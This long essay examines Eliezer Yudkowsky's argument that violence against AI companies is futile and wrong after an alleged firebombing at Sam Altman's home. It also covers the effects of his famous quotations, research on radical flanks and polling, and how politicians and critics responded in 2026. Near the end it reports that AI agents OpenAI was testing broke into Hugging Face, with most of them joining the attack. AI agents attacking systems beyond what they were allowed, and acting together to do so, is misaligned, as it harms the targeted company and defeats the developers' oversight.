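He also thinks everyone in the industry is replaceable. If Demis Hassabis decided to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would fire and replace him. If a government ruined one company, its rivals would buy its chips. If one researcher died by accident before making a discovery, somebody else would find a different piece of the puzzle a few months later.

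Activists in other causes can achieve part of what they want. Someone who prevents one coal-fired power plant keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air, and someone who opposes abortion may count each one prevented as a success. But Yudkowsky argues that stopping 5 percent of AI research would only make everybody die slightly later, rather than save 5 percent of humanity.

He asks people who think his beliefs must lead to violence whether news of his arrest for attacking an AI company's headquarters would convince them that superintelligence will never happen. He says he gets blank stares. He compares himself to people in 1945 who expected nuclear weapons to be used eventually if every country had them. They worked for agreements to stop the weapons from spreading, and did not attack the owners of uranium mines to prove their sincerity.

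If he is right that attacks also damage the movement, the enormous stakes that seemed to excuse violence would make it much worse. An attack that made a treaty less likely, and so raised the chance of extinction by one in a million, would cause 8,000 deaths on average.

### Whether "it would not work" is enough

Yudkowsky's argument is convincing about a single attack on one executive, since Altman's death would not have stopped OpenAI, much less its competitors. But the argument has gaps, which some people pointed out in replies to his essay.

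Yudkowsky grants that losing some researchers would buy slightly more time, which is valuable to somebody who hopes for a treaty. The reader who found the puppy comparison unpersuasive guessed that the attacker had expected to gain time by removing Altman. That reader rightly considered this an oversimplified picture of how AI companies work, but Yudkowsky's argument leaves a gap because it does not rule out a short delay.

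A second commenter suggested that the attacker might have wanted to change incentives through fear, since people who like money and prestige do not want to die violently. This fits the allegations better. According to prosecutors, Moreno-Gama carried a list of executives' names and addresses, and the document urged others to carry on. Pointing out that one executive is replaceable will not dissuade someone who imagines a campaign of intimidation.

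Yudkowsky's point about other countries still applies. Scaring Americans out of the industry would not affect laboratories in China, and a government that faced such a campaign would probably protect its companies and prosecute the campaigners. But this depends on a prediction about how the public and politicians would react, which is harder to establish than the fact that Google can hire another chief executive.

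Yudkowsky supports the prediction with statistics showing that nonviolent movements more often achieve their goals, especially in states with functioning police. The best-known figures are from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. About 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. But those campaigns were trying to bring down governments or win independence, so they are weak evidence about campaigns to regulate a technology.

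A commenter who had reviewed research on protests thought protests were a closer match for the firebombing than uprisings were. He was 90 percent confident that peaceful protests work and 80 percent confident that violent ones do not, but only 40 percent confident that violent protests backfire. Yudkowsky needs the stronger claim that attacks harm the cause, because a desperate person who believes only that they fail can tell himself that trying one does no damage.

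Another commenter distrusted the research altogether. He argued that successful violent groups can frighten people out of calling them violent, and that no academic wants to write a paper showing that violence works. He cited the American revolutionaries and the founders of the Soviet Union. Others replied that those groups operated in countries without the functioning police that Yudkowsky had specified. He also cited the Weathermen, a militant American group of the 1970s, because some former members now hold university posts, but that does not show that the group achieved its aims.

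Even if every factual claim in the reply is true, it covers only the present situation. If one laboratory, with one team and one copy of its work, were a day away from building a superintelligence and no other group could follow for decades, an attack might work, and an argument based entirely on futility would give no reason against it. Yudkowsky does not think the world looks like that, but someone else might convince himself that it does.

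### What they say about right and wrong

Yudkowsky deliberately left the moral argument aside. He was answering accelerationists who had asked, in effect, why people who expected extinction from AI were not already violent. He wrote that he could have replied that they are good people with morals, but that some readers would find this unconvincing, whereas "It would not work" answers everyone. That is a sensible way to address a person who has already decided that survival overrides morality. But if such a person disputes the claim that violence would not work, the reply offers no other reason against it.

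*The "Rational" Conclusion* is correct about the reply it quotes, but Yudkowsky considers violence wrong as well as useless. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he writes that "the tiniest bit of sense" would rule out an act like a firebombing for the movement's sake, but he also describes such acts as bad and speaks of people who throw away their morals. He writes that Altman should fear no violence beyond the ordinary force of law, "nor fire in the night", and ends by hoping to save everyone, Altman included.

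Yudkowsky had also given a moral reason against violence long before anyone attacked an AI company. In a 2008 essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he argued that people run on "corrupted hardware", because evolution made them good at finding noble reasons for doing things that benefit themselves. Someone who concludes that he must commit a terrible act for the greater good should therefore distrust that conclusion. This argument also applies to the example of the lone laboratory. The attacker may be certain that he has found the one case where violence works, but people in his position have often felt certain and been wrong.

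Still, Yudkowsky is not a pacifist, and in 2023 he named John Brown as someone a person could defend. The first commenter on his 2026 essay pressed him on this, agreeing that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denying that states always provide predictable punishment and that private people who use force are always vigilantes. He argued, for example, that Parliament's force against Charles I in the English Civil War was legitimate because Parliament kept to the norms that the king was breaking. He expected most people who take up arms without any legal recourse to be deranged, but thought nobody should hope that sane people with good arguments will refrain from acting against people "who seem to be trying to kill everyone".

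That is about as close as anyone in the discussion came to endorsing the step from extinction to private force, and it shows that a careful reader can finish Yudkowsky's essay without being persuaded. It also depends on people having no other recourse. American opponents of AI can vote, sue, strike and lobby, and Yudkowsky says that politicians changed a proposed datacenter ban after he talked to them. Most people's view of defensive force would also exclude the attack on Altman because he was at home at four in the morning and not about to kill anyone.

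Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, offered a simpler principle when he announced the federal charges: "Violence cannot be the norm for expressing disagreement." Nearly everyone accepts this, but it is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks he is defending his family from death rather than expressing disagreement. The argument about corrupted hardware is probably more useful for that person, because he can accept it without giving up his fear, as long as he becomes less confident in his own judgment.

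### Violent talk from the other side

Yudkowsky accuses some accelerationists of trying to goad his side into violence, both before and after the attack, though he is careful to call them "bad apples and not a bad barrel". He tells young readers to consider why an opponent would taunt them this way. He argues that people who thought violence would hurt the AI industry would be afraid of it, so the taunts are a sign that the taunters expect to gain from it. The advice is shrewd, but the taunts are weak evidence that violence would benefit the industry, since people also taunt for fun, and those who do it for advantage may be wrong about who would benefit.

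Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* reports that, later in 2026, the journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an industry watchdog, connected an X account called "John Doomer" to Build American AI, a sister organisation of the AI industry's super PAC. Two weeks before the attack on Altman, the account had answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". People associated with the super PAC had blamed this kind of language for the attacks on Altman.

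If Lorenz and Johnston are right, some of the violent talk that the public attributes to doomers came from an account with ties to the doomers' opponents. That would be worse than a fabricated quotation, because it invents the speaker as well as the words. But the closeness of the dates isn't enough to blame the account for the firebombing, and blaming it requires the same evidence as blaming TIME.

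### What research can say

Many people believe that the world is about to end, but few of them become violent. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 39 percent of American adults said that humanity was living in the end times. Jehovah's Witnesses expect Armageddon and refuse military service. However, members of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, who expected an apocalyptic war, released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed more than a dozen people. Their beliefs about their own part in the catastrophe seem to have mattered more than their expectation of it. Aum's leader taught his followers to kill, whereas Yudkowsky tells his that killing is futile.

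Religious apocalypses are an imperfect comparison, because believers usually think God has settled the outcome, while Yudkowsky and Soares think people can still prevent the catastrophe they predict. Their readers therefore have a reason to act that a person awaiting Armageddon may not have, but they also have lawful ways to act on it.

There is some evidence that violent language has an effect. In *Fueling the Fire* (2014), Nathan Kalmoe ran an experiment in which some people read political messages with mildly violent metaphors, such as fighting for a cause, and others read versions without them. The metaphors increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities, but did not have a comparable effect on everyone. The experiment measured survey answers, not behavior. The finding gives some support to Alioto, who wanted Yudkowsky to avoid violent rhetoric, but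 less to Weiss-Blatt, because a calm statement that AI might cause extinction contains no violent metaphor.

Mental illness is also more common among people who attack alone. In *A False Dichotomy?* (2015), Emily Corner and Paul Gill found a history of it in about a third of 119 lone attackers, compared with about 3 percent of terrorist group members. Illness and rhetoric can both contribute to an attack, since a man in psychosis may fixate on whatever frightens the people around him. The court will have to decide what Moreno-Gama's condition was, but it may not decide where his fear of AI came from.

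### What would connect a sentence to an attack

To show that the airstrike sentence contributed to the firebombing, an investigator would first need to know that Moreno-Gama had read it. His messages, browsing history or document could show this. The investigator would then need to know whether Moreno-Gama treated it as a reason for the attack, since he could have read the TIME article and got his plan from somewhere else.

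The targets and the timing both count against a direct link. Yudkowsky wrote about governments destroying a datacenter under a treaty, whereas Moreno-Gama allegedly attacked a house and threatened an office, and Kirchner's colleagues feared for the employees of AI companies. Yudkowsky's article had also been public for more than two and a half years before either case. A general atmosphere of alarm is a more plausible influence on both men than his one sentence, but hundreds of people contributed to that atmosphere.

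It would also matter which version an attacker had read, because the "bombing" paraphrase usually leaves out that Yudkowsky was writing about action by governments. If someone read only the paraphrase and acted on it, the people who left that out would share the responsibility. Critics who fear that Yudkowsky's words will inspire attacks therefore have a particular reason to quote him accurately.

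Some critics argue that the statements can lead to violence even if they can't be linked to a particular attacker. They use the term "stochastic terrorism" for speech that makes an attack likely, although nobody can predict who will carry it out. Yudkowsky refuses to let a madman decide what others may say, and answers that under this standard critics of AI would have to keep silent about a technology that may already be as dangerous as a hostile state.

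His answer is a good reply to a demand for silence, but it does not show that wording has no effect. Researchers could test that by randomly assigning readers to see the original paragraph from TIME, the "bombing" paraphrase, or a plain statement that AI might cause extinction, and then asking all of them about private attacks on AI companies. If only the paraphrase raised support for violence, the fault would lie mainly with the people who changed the words. If the plain statement raised it as much as the other two, Weiss-Blatt would be right that the belief itself is the problem, and Hinton would have to worry about encouraging violence as much as Yudkowsky.

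## What the quotations did to the field's public image

The effective altruists who objected to the TIME article in 2023 feared that it would make the field lose credibility, while MIRI expects blunt statements to win the public over. Researchers have tested only parts of these predictions, in experiments on misleading excerpts, headlines about extinction, and how radicals affect support for moderates. None of the main experiments used the airstrike sentence, a p(doom) figure or the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, so none isolates the effect of the famous quotations.

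### Excerpts and their context

The communication researcher Matthew McGlone studied what he calls "contextomy", cutting words out of a passage in a way that distorts the speaker's meaning. He reported in 2005 that readers form a false impression of what the speaker intended, which can then affect how they understand the same words in their original context. Restoring the context therefore does not reliably correct the impression.

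Research on corrections supports this. In 1994 the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of reports about a warehouse fire. The participants first read that a closet held paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. Many still blamed the cylinders, but fewer did when the correction included another cause for the fire.

If people treat quotations about AI similarly, Yudkowsky and Shapira expect too much from sending them to the original. Someone who first heard "bombing datacenters" may read the TIME paragraph with a truck bomb already in mind. Explaining what Yudkowsky did propose would probably help more than denying that he said it.

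First impressions can change, though. The reader in Yudkowsky's community who remembered the article as a call for nuclear strikes reread it and withdrew the claim. McGlone's result also concerns excerpts that distort, so it is not a reason to dismiss John Alioto, who heard the whole enforcement paragraph and had specific objections to it.

### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

A common complaint about the field is that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing. The complaint is older than the famous quotations. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo warned in *Nature* in 2016 of a blind spot in AI research, and the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) were already tired of superintelligence stories. One said that books by Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom contained wonderful stories, but that a risk is not the greatest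 one just because it is easy to talk about.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people split evenly between the United States and Britain in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short text, that presented AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

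The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They had no consistent effect on concern about present harms. In May, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. In June, with a larger sample, the difference disappeared. Even people who had just read about extinction thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

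This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes readers forget about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the famous quotations, because rewriting every headline in the same sober style removed the drama that makes Yudkowsky's sentences memorable. None of the 19 outcomes that Hoes and Gilardi measured was readers' opinion of the people giving the warnings, so the results wouldn't show whether readers became more contemptuous of doomers even as they grew more worried about AI.

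The complaint about distraction is also made about institutions, but a survey of readers cannot test that claim. A foundation with a fixed budget, unlike a newspaper reader, has to choose between causes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) grants that Hoes and Gilardi's result weighs against distraction in individuals, but notes that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

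### Whether radicals help or hurt moderates

The people who worry most about quotations from Yudkowsky are often moderates in AI safety, who fear being judged by his reputation. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the influence of a movement's extreme wing on support for its moderates. The effect is negative when the public blames the moderates for the radicals, and positive when the moderates look reasonable by comparison.

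*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 participants. Each participant read about one activist group and then about a second, peaceful group, described identically to everyone. The researchers varied the first group's aims and tactics independently. In the climate activism experiment, for example, the first group wanted to end the use of fossil fuels either within a year or, for cars and heating, over 15 years. Its members either organised marches and teach-ins or damaged companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

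The table gives the average support for the second group in the climate experiment, where a higher number means more support.

| | First group had moderate aims | First group had radical aims |
|---|---|---|
| **First group used peaceful tactics** | 68.4 | 70.2 |
| **First group used radical tactics** | 73.5 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics by one group made the peaceful group look less extreme and raised support for it by about a seventh of a standard deviation, a small gain similar to one in an earlier experiment on animal rights. Radical aims had no reliable effect on support for the peaceful group in either experiment. Both radical tactics and radical aims reduced support for the group that adopted them. In the animal rights experiment, average support for that group was 4.46 when its aims were moderate and 2.53 when it wanted to end all use of animals.

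Yudkowsky has radical aims but moderate tactics, since he writes books and talks to politicians. Going by these results, his proposals would reduce support for him without making other people in AI safety more popular. Stop AI is a closer match for the radical group, because its members blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, much as Simpson and colleagues' animal rights radicals kept people out of meat producers' offices. Its aims were radical too. Weiss-Blatt found a since-deleted proposal by the group to imprison for life anyone who trained a neural network with more than a set amount of computing. An organisation that publishes one-sentence statements should look mild next to Stop AI.

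But the contrast depends on the public seeing two groups. Simpson and colleagues expected the benefit to shrink, and perhaps reverse, if a movement's opponents could persuade people that its factions were one group or closely aligned. Some critics of AI safety do something close to this. If, as Gyges claims, everyone else in the field is a smokescreen for Yudkowsky's circle, there are no moderates to compare Yudkowsky with. The experiments also presented the two groups one after the other, which Simpson and colleagues thought might have favoured the contrast. A voter who heard about Yudkowsky's airstrike sentence in 2023 might not come across another safety researcher until 2026, and by then she may not distinguish between the two.

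Other experiments have given mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had people read an invented newspaper article about a protest. The 485 participants in the first study read about a campaign against a British university's cuts to sustainable catering, and the 455 in the second read about an American campaign against fracking. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the first study, but in the second it only lowered support for the radicals. People who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the tactics. If that also applies to words, it may help explain why some of the most anguished criticism of the TIME article came from people who feared AI themselves.

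Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff had earlier found that extreme protest makes people identify less with the cause. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, their six experiments covered movements such as animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. The two findings are compatible, because radicals can put people off their own protest while making a separate, more moderate group look better. But all of this research is about protest, and a proposal that governments use force is neither a protest nor private violence. People may see it as worse than a sit-in, or as ordinary foreign policy.

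### Press coverage and polls

Fewer studies look at what newspapers print. Hoes and Gilardi cite Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins's 2023 analysis of British headlines about ChatGPT for the observation that alarmist coverage of AI often follows existential-risk themes. That shows how easily the subject becomes a frightening headline, but it doesn't separate headlines that quote a doomer from those that don't.

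Some newspapers and journals criticised the field itself. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how the public weighs catastrophic risks, examines a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. It also cites a *Washington Post* article from a week later about how elite universities such as Stanford had become fixated on the AI apocalypse. The newspaper placed the idea "at the fringes of tech culture" and quoted critics who thought it sounded more like religion than research.

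These pieces came out within three months of the TIME article, but that is weak evidence that Yudkowsky set their tone. The *Nature* editorial also came out soon after the Center for AI Safety's much milder statement. Its editors wanted people to discuss present risks instead of a future doomsday, and better wording from Yudkowsky would not have met that objection.

Polls since then show that Americans have grown warier of AI. In early April 2023, days after the TIME article, YouGov found that 46 percent of American adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. By autumn 2026, 64 percent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, according to the Democratic pollster David Shor. The questions differ, so concern did not necessarily rise by 18 points, but the YouGov poll shows that a large minority was already worried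 in 2023.

Shor's figures appear in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz on his blog, thezvi. Mowshowitz shares much of Yudkowsky's fear of AI. The post also cites a national poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development, but Mowshowitz doubted that the full shift would hold up among people who rarely think about AI. In Shor's data, voters ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues by importance, about level with crime. Eighty percent expected widespread job losses, more than expected a threat to survival.

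These polls measure opinions of AI, which can easily differ from opinions of the people who warn against it. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* cites an NBC survey in which 46 percent of Americans had a negative impression of AI and 26 percent a positive one, but also notes that some of the industry's opponents dismiss warnings of extinction as part of its hype. Those opponents would count toward the 46 percent but have a low opinion of Yudkowsky. A pollster could test the quotation's effect by showing half the respondents the airstrike sentence, including its "if", and then asking all of them their opinion of AI safety researchers.

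### The lines in politics

The clearest early use of the quotations against regulation was the June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* by Marc Andreessen, an investor whose firm later lobbied against AI bills. He wrote that believers in AI risk were arguing for restrictions ranging from a ban on AI development to airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war. He left out the agreement that the airstrike was meant to enforce, and turned a willingness to run "some risk" of a nuclear exchange into a demand for nuclear war. He also attributed to a group of believers what one man had written in a magazine.

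Officials who quoted the airstrike sentence to oppose a bill are much harder to find. A reporter, not an official, raised the "everyone will die" line at the White House in 2023. Officials who dislike the field usually attack its fearful tone. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. That October David Sacks, who led the White House's AI policy, accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering", though Anthropic's public statements are far milder than Yudkowsky's.

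The same was true in September 2026, when the argument about extinction was at its loudest. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026), a newsletter on the politics of AI, covered two television interviews that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, gave on 13 September. Johnson opposed a moratorium, warned about China and said that the companies had a responsibility to make their products safe. The day before, Sacks had answered Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace by telling him that Anthropic was free to slow down on its own. Neither man's arguments depended on Yudkowsky, and they work equally well against a moderate.

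Other politicians sought out the speakers. In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, held up *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in Congress. Bernie Sanders posted his video with Yudkowsky on 4 March, and three weeks later he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to ban datacenter construction until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. In arguing for the bill, Sanders cited the economy, democracy and finally "our very survival as human beings". Soares spoke that month in San Francisco at what Understanding AI called the largest AI safety protest in American history.

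Mowshowitz also credits the book with persuading Representative Greg Casar of the danger of extinction, and presents this as proof that Yudkowsky's methods work. Mowshowitz is an ally of Yudkowsky, and one congressman is a small sample, but the case is closer to what MIRI hoped for than anything in the polls. In September Soares told *New York* magazine about a meeting in Washington with one representative that kept growing as others came in. He thought there must have been six members "frantically asking a bunch of questions", including how much time was left.

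So Yudkowsky's most notorious sentence didn't keep politicians away from him or his co-author, but that doesn't mean it helped. Sanders had introduced Yudkowsky as an expert, which wouldn't have told a viewer new to him that he had written about airstrikes. Weiss-Blatt would see this as more of the softening she found in the documentary. It's also possible that Sanders knew about the sentence and considered it minor next to the warning.

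### The essays of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned in a post that AI could kill everyone. According to Duncan's *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), the post drew more than a hundred million views within a day, and more than two dozen members of Congress said something had to be done. Elon Musk called the affair a psy-op. Within weeks, several writers were using the history of Yudkowsky's community to argue that readers should distrust the alarm.

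Duncan, a software engineer, argued that people need to understand who is giving the warning to judge it. He traced the loudest warnings to a 25-year-old internet subculture whose alumni now work in laboratories, safety institutes and the foundations that pay for research. He described a ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025, where nearly 500 people sat in a music hall as the lights went out one by one. Its organiser, Raymond Arnold, told them, "I don't think we're gonna make it."

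Duncan quoted Arnold fairly, naming the occasion and explaining that Arnold put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50 percent. The quotation shows that some people in the field hold their fear the way others hold a religion, which bears on whether they can judge evidence calmly. The quotation is weaker evidence about Coxon, who had spent three years helping to train large models at OpenAI and Anthropic. That work might frighten someone who had never heard of the ceremony. Hinton came to his fears from a university career.

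In Greenwood's satire *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (2026), the government sidelines its aviation experts and pays hobbyists to study whether superintelligent dogs might grow thumbs and use drones to kill everyone, while ordinary drones keep hitting passenger jets. An image linking to the TIME article is captioned "well, that's a very weird thing to say". The satire applies the complaint about distraction to institutions, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments do not settle that version of it.

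The satire works because nobody is trying to build a superintelligent dog, but several of the world's richest companies are trying to build superintelligence, and some of the people doing it say they are afraid. Greenwood knows this and finds it suspicious that companies would advertise their products as deadly while asking for organised regulatory power. Either way, who should write the rules does not depend on how weird the TIME article was, because a strange person can be right about a danger while a sensible aviation expert might still be the better regulator.

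In October, Gyges quoted the nuclear sentence from TIME in full and summarised it as advocating "risking nuclear war to prevent AI research" anywhere on Earth. "Risking" is accurate, unlike some of the 2023 wording, but "AI research" is too broad. Greenwood's essay links to Gyges's newsletter for one claim about the community's private life, so a reader of both might count the same accusation twice.

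Critics on the left also doubted that the alarm was sincere, which is nearly the opposite of calling it fanatical. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested in the *American Prospect* article *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that OpenAI and Anthropic might want a slowdown because they were burning through investors' money. They also asked why anyone should panic when existing laws were available. In November, Hauser (2026) wrote in *Taking AI Safety Seriously* that if advocates truly believed in catastrophic risks, they would compromise on their preferred policies to prevent them.

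Hauser's charge is about conduct, so quotations cannot settle it. Some conduct counts against it. Coxon gave up his equity by leaving two months before it vested, and Mowshowitz mentions Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from Google because he thought his work on faster AI chips would speed up something already moving too fast. Mowshowitz also argues that companies using fear as marketing would not discourage their employees from talking about extinction. That is a fair point about the employees, but it doesn't clear the companies, whose executives might want both quiet staff and regulation that suits them.

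These essays show what critics wrote, but not how many readers changed their minds. A new statement by Coxon prompted most of the critics to write, and they used the famous older ones to explain it.

### What else changed

The TIME article appeared four months after ChatGPT, when millions of people were talking to a capable machine for the first time. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction created hype and investment in AI, and offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT created the interest and investment, which then led to more concern about extinction. The same explanation fits the field's sudden prominence in 2023. Journalists would have looked for someone to explain the danger even without Yudkowsky's article, though they might have found a gentler speaker.

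In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). According to Mowshowitz, political attention began growing faster with this incident and reached its tipping point with Coxon's resignation. Shor reported that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week that autumn as in the whole previous year.

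By then the airstrike sentence had been in print for three and a half years and the book for a year, so they can't by themselves explain a sudden surge. The incident and the resignation are much better explanations. The older statements could still have affected how people responded. Casar, for example, had read the book before the agents attacked Hugging Face, and Mowshowitz thinks it prepared him to take the attack seriously. Someone who knew Yudkowsky only as the man who wanted to bomb datacenters might have been slower to listen, though an AI breaking into a real company is persuasive evidence regardless of who predicted it.

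Public hostility to AI also has causes unrelated to fears of extinction. Understanding AI lists child safety advocates who worry about chatbots, unions from taxi drivers to Hollywood actors, and people who don't want a datacenter next door. Many campaigners against datacenters object mainly to their water use, which some AI safety advocates consider a greatly exaggerated problem. These groups have made it easier for politicians to criticise AI companies, and so to be seen with Soares or Yudkowsky, without either man persuading the groups' members of anything.
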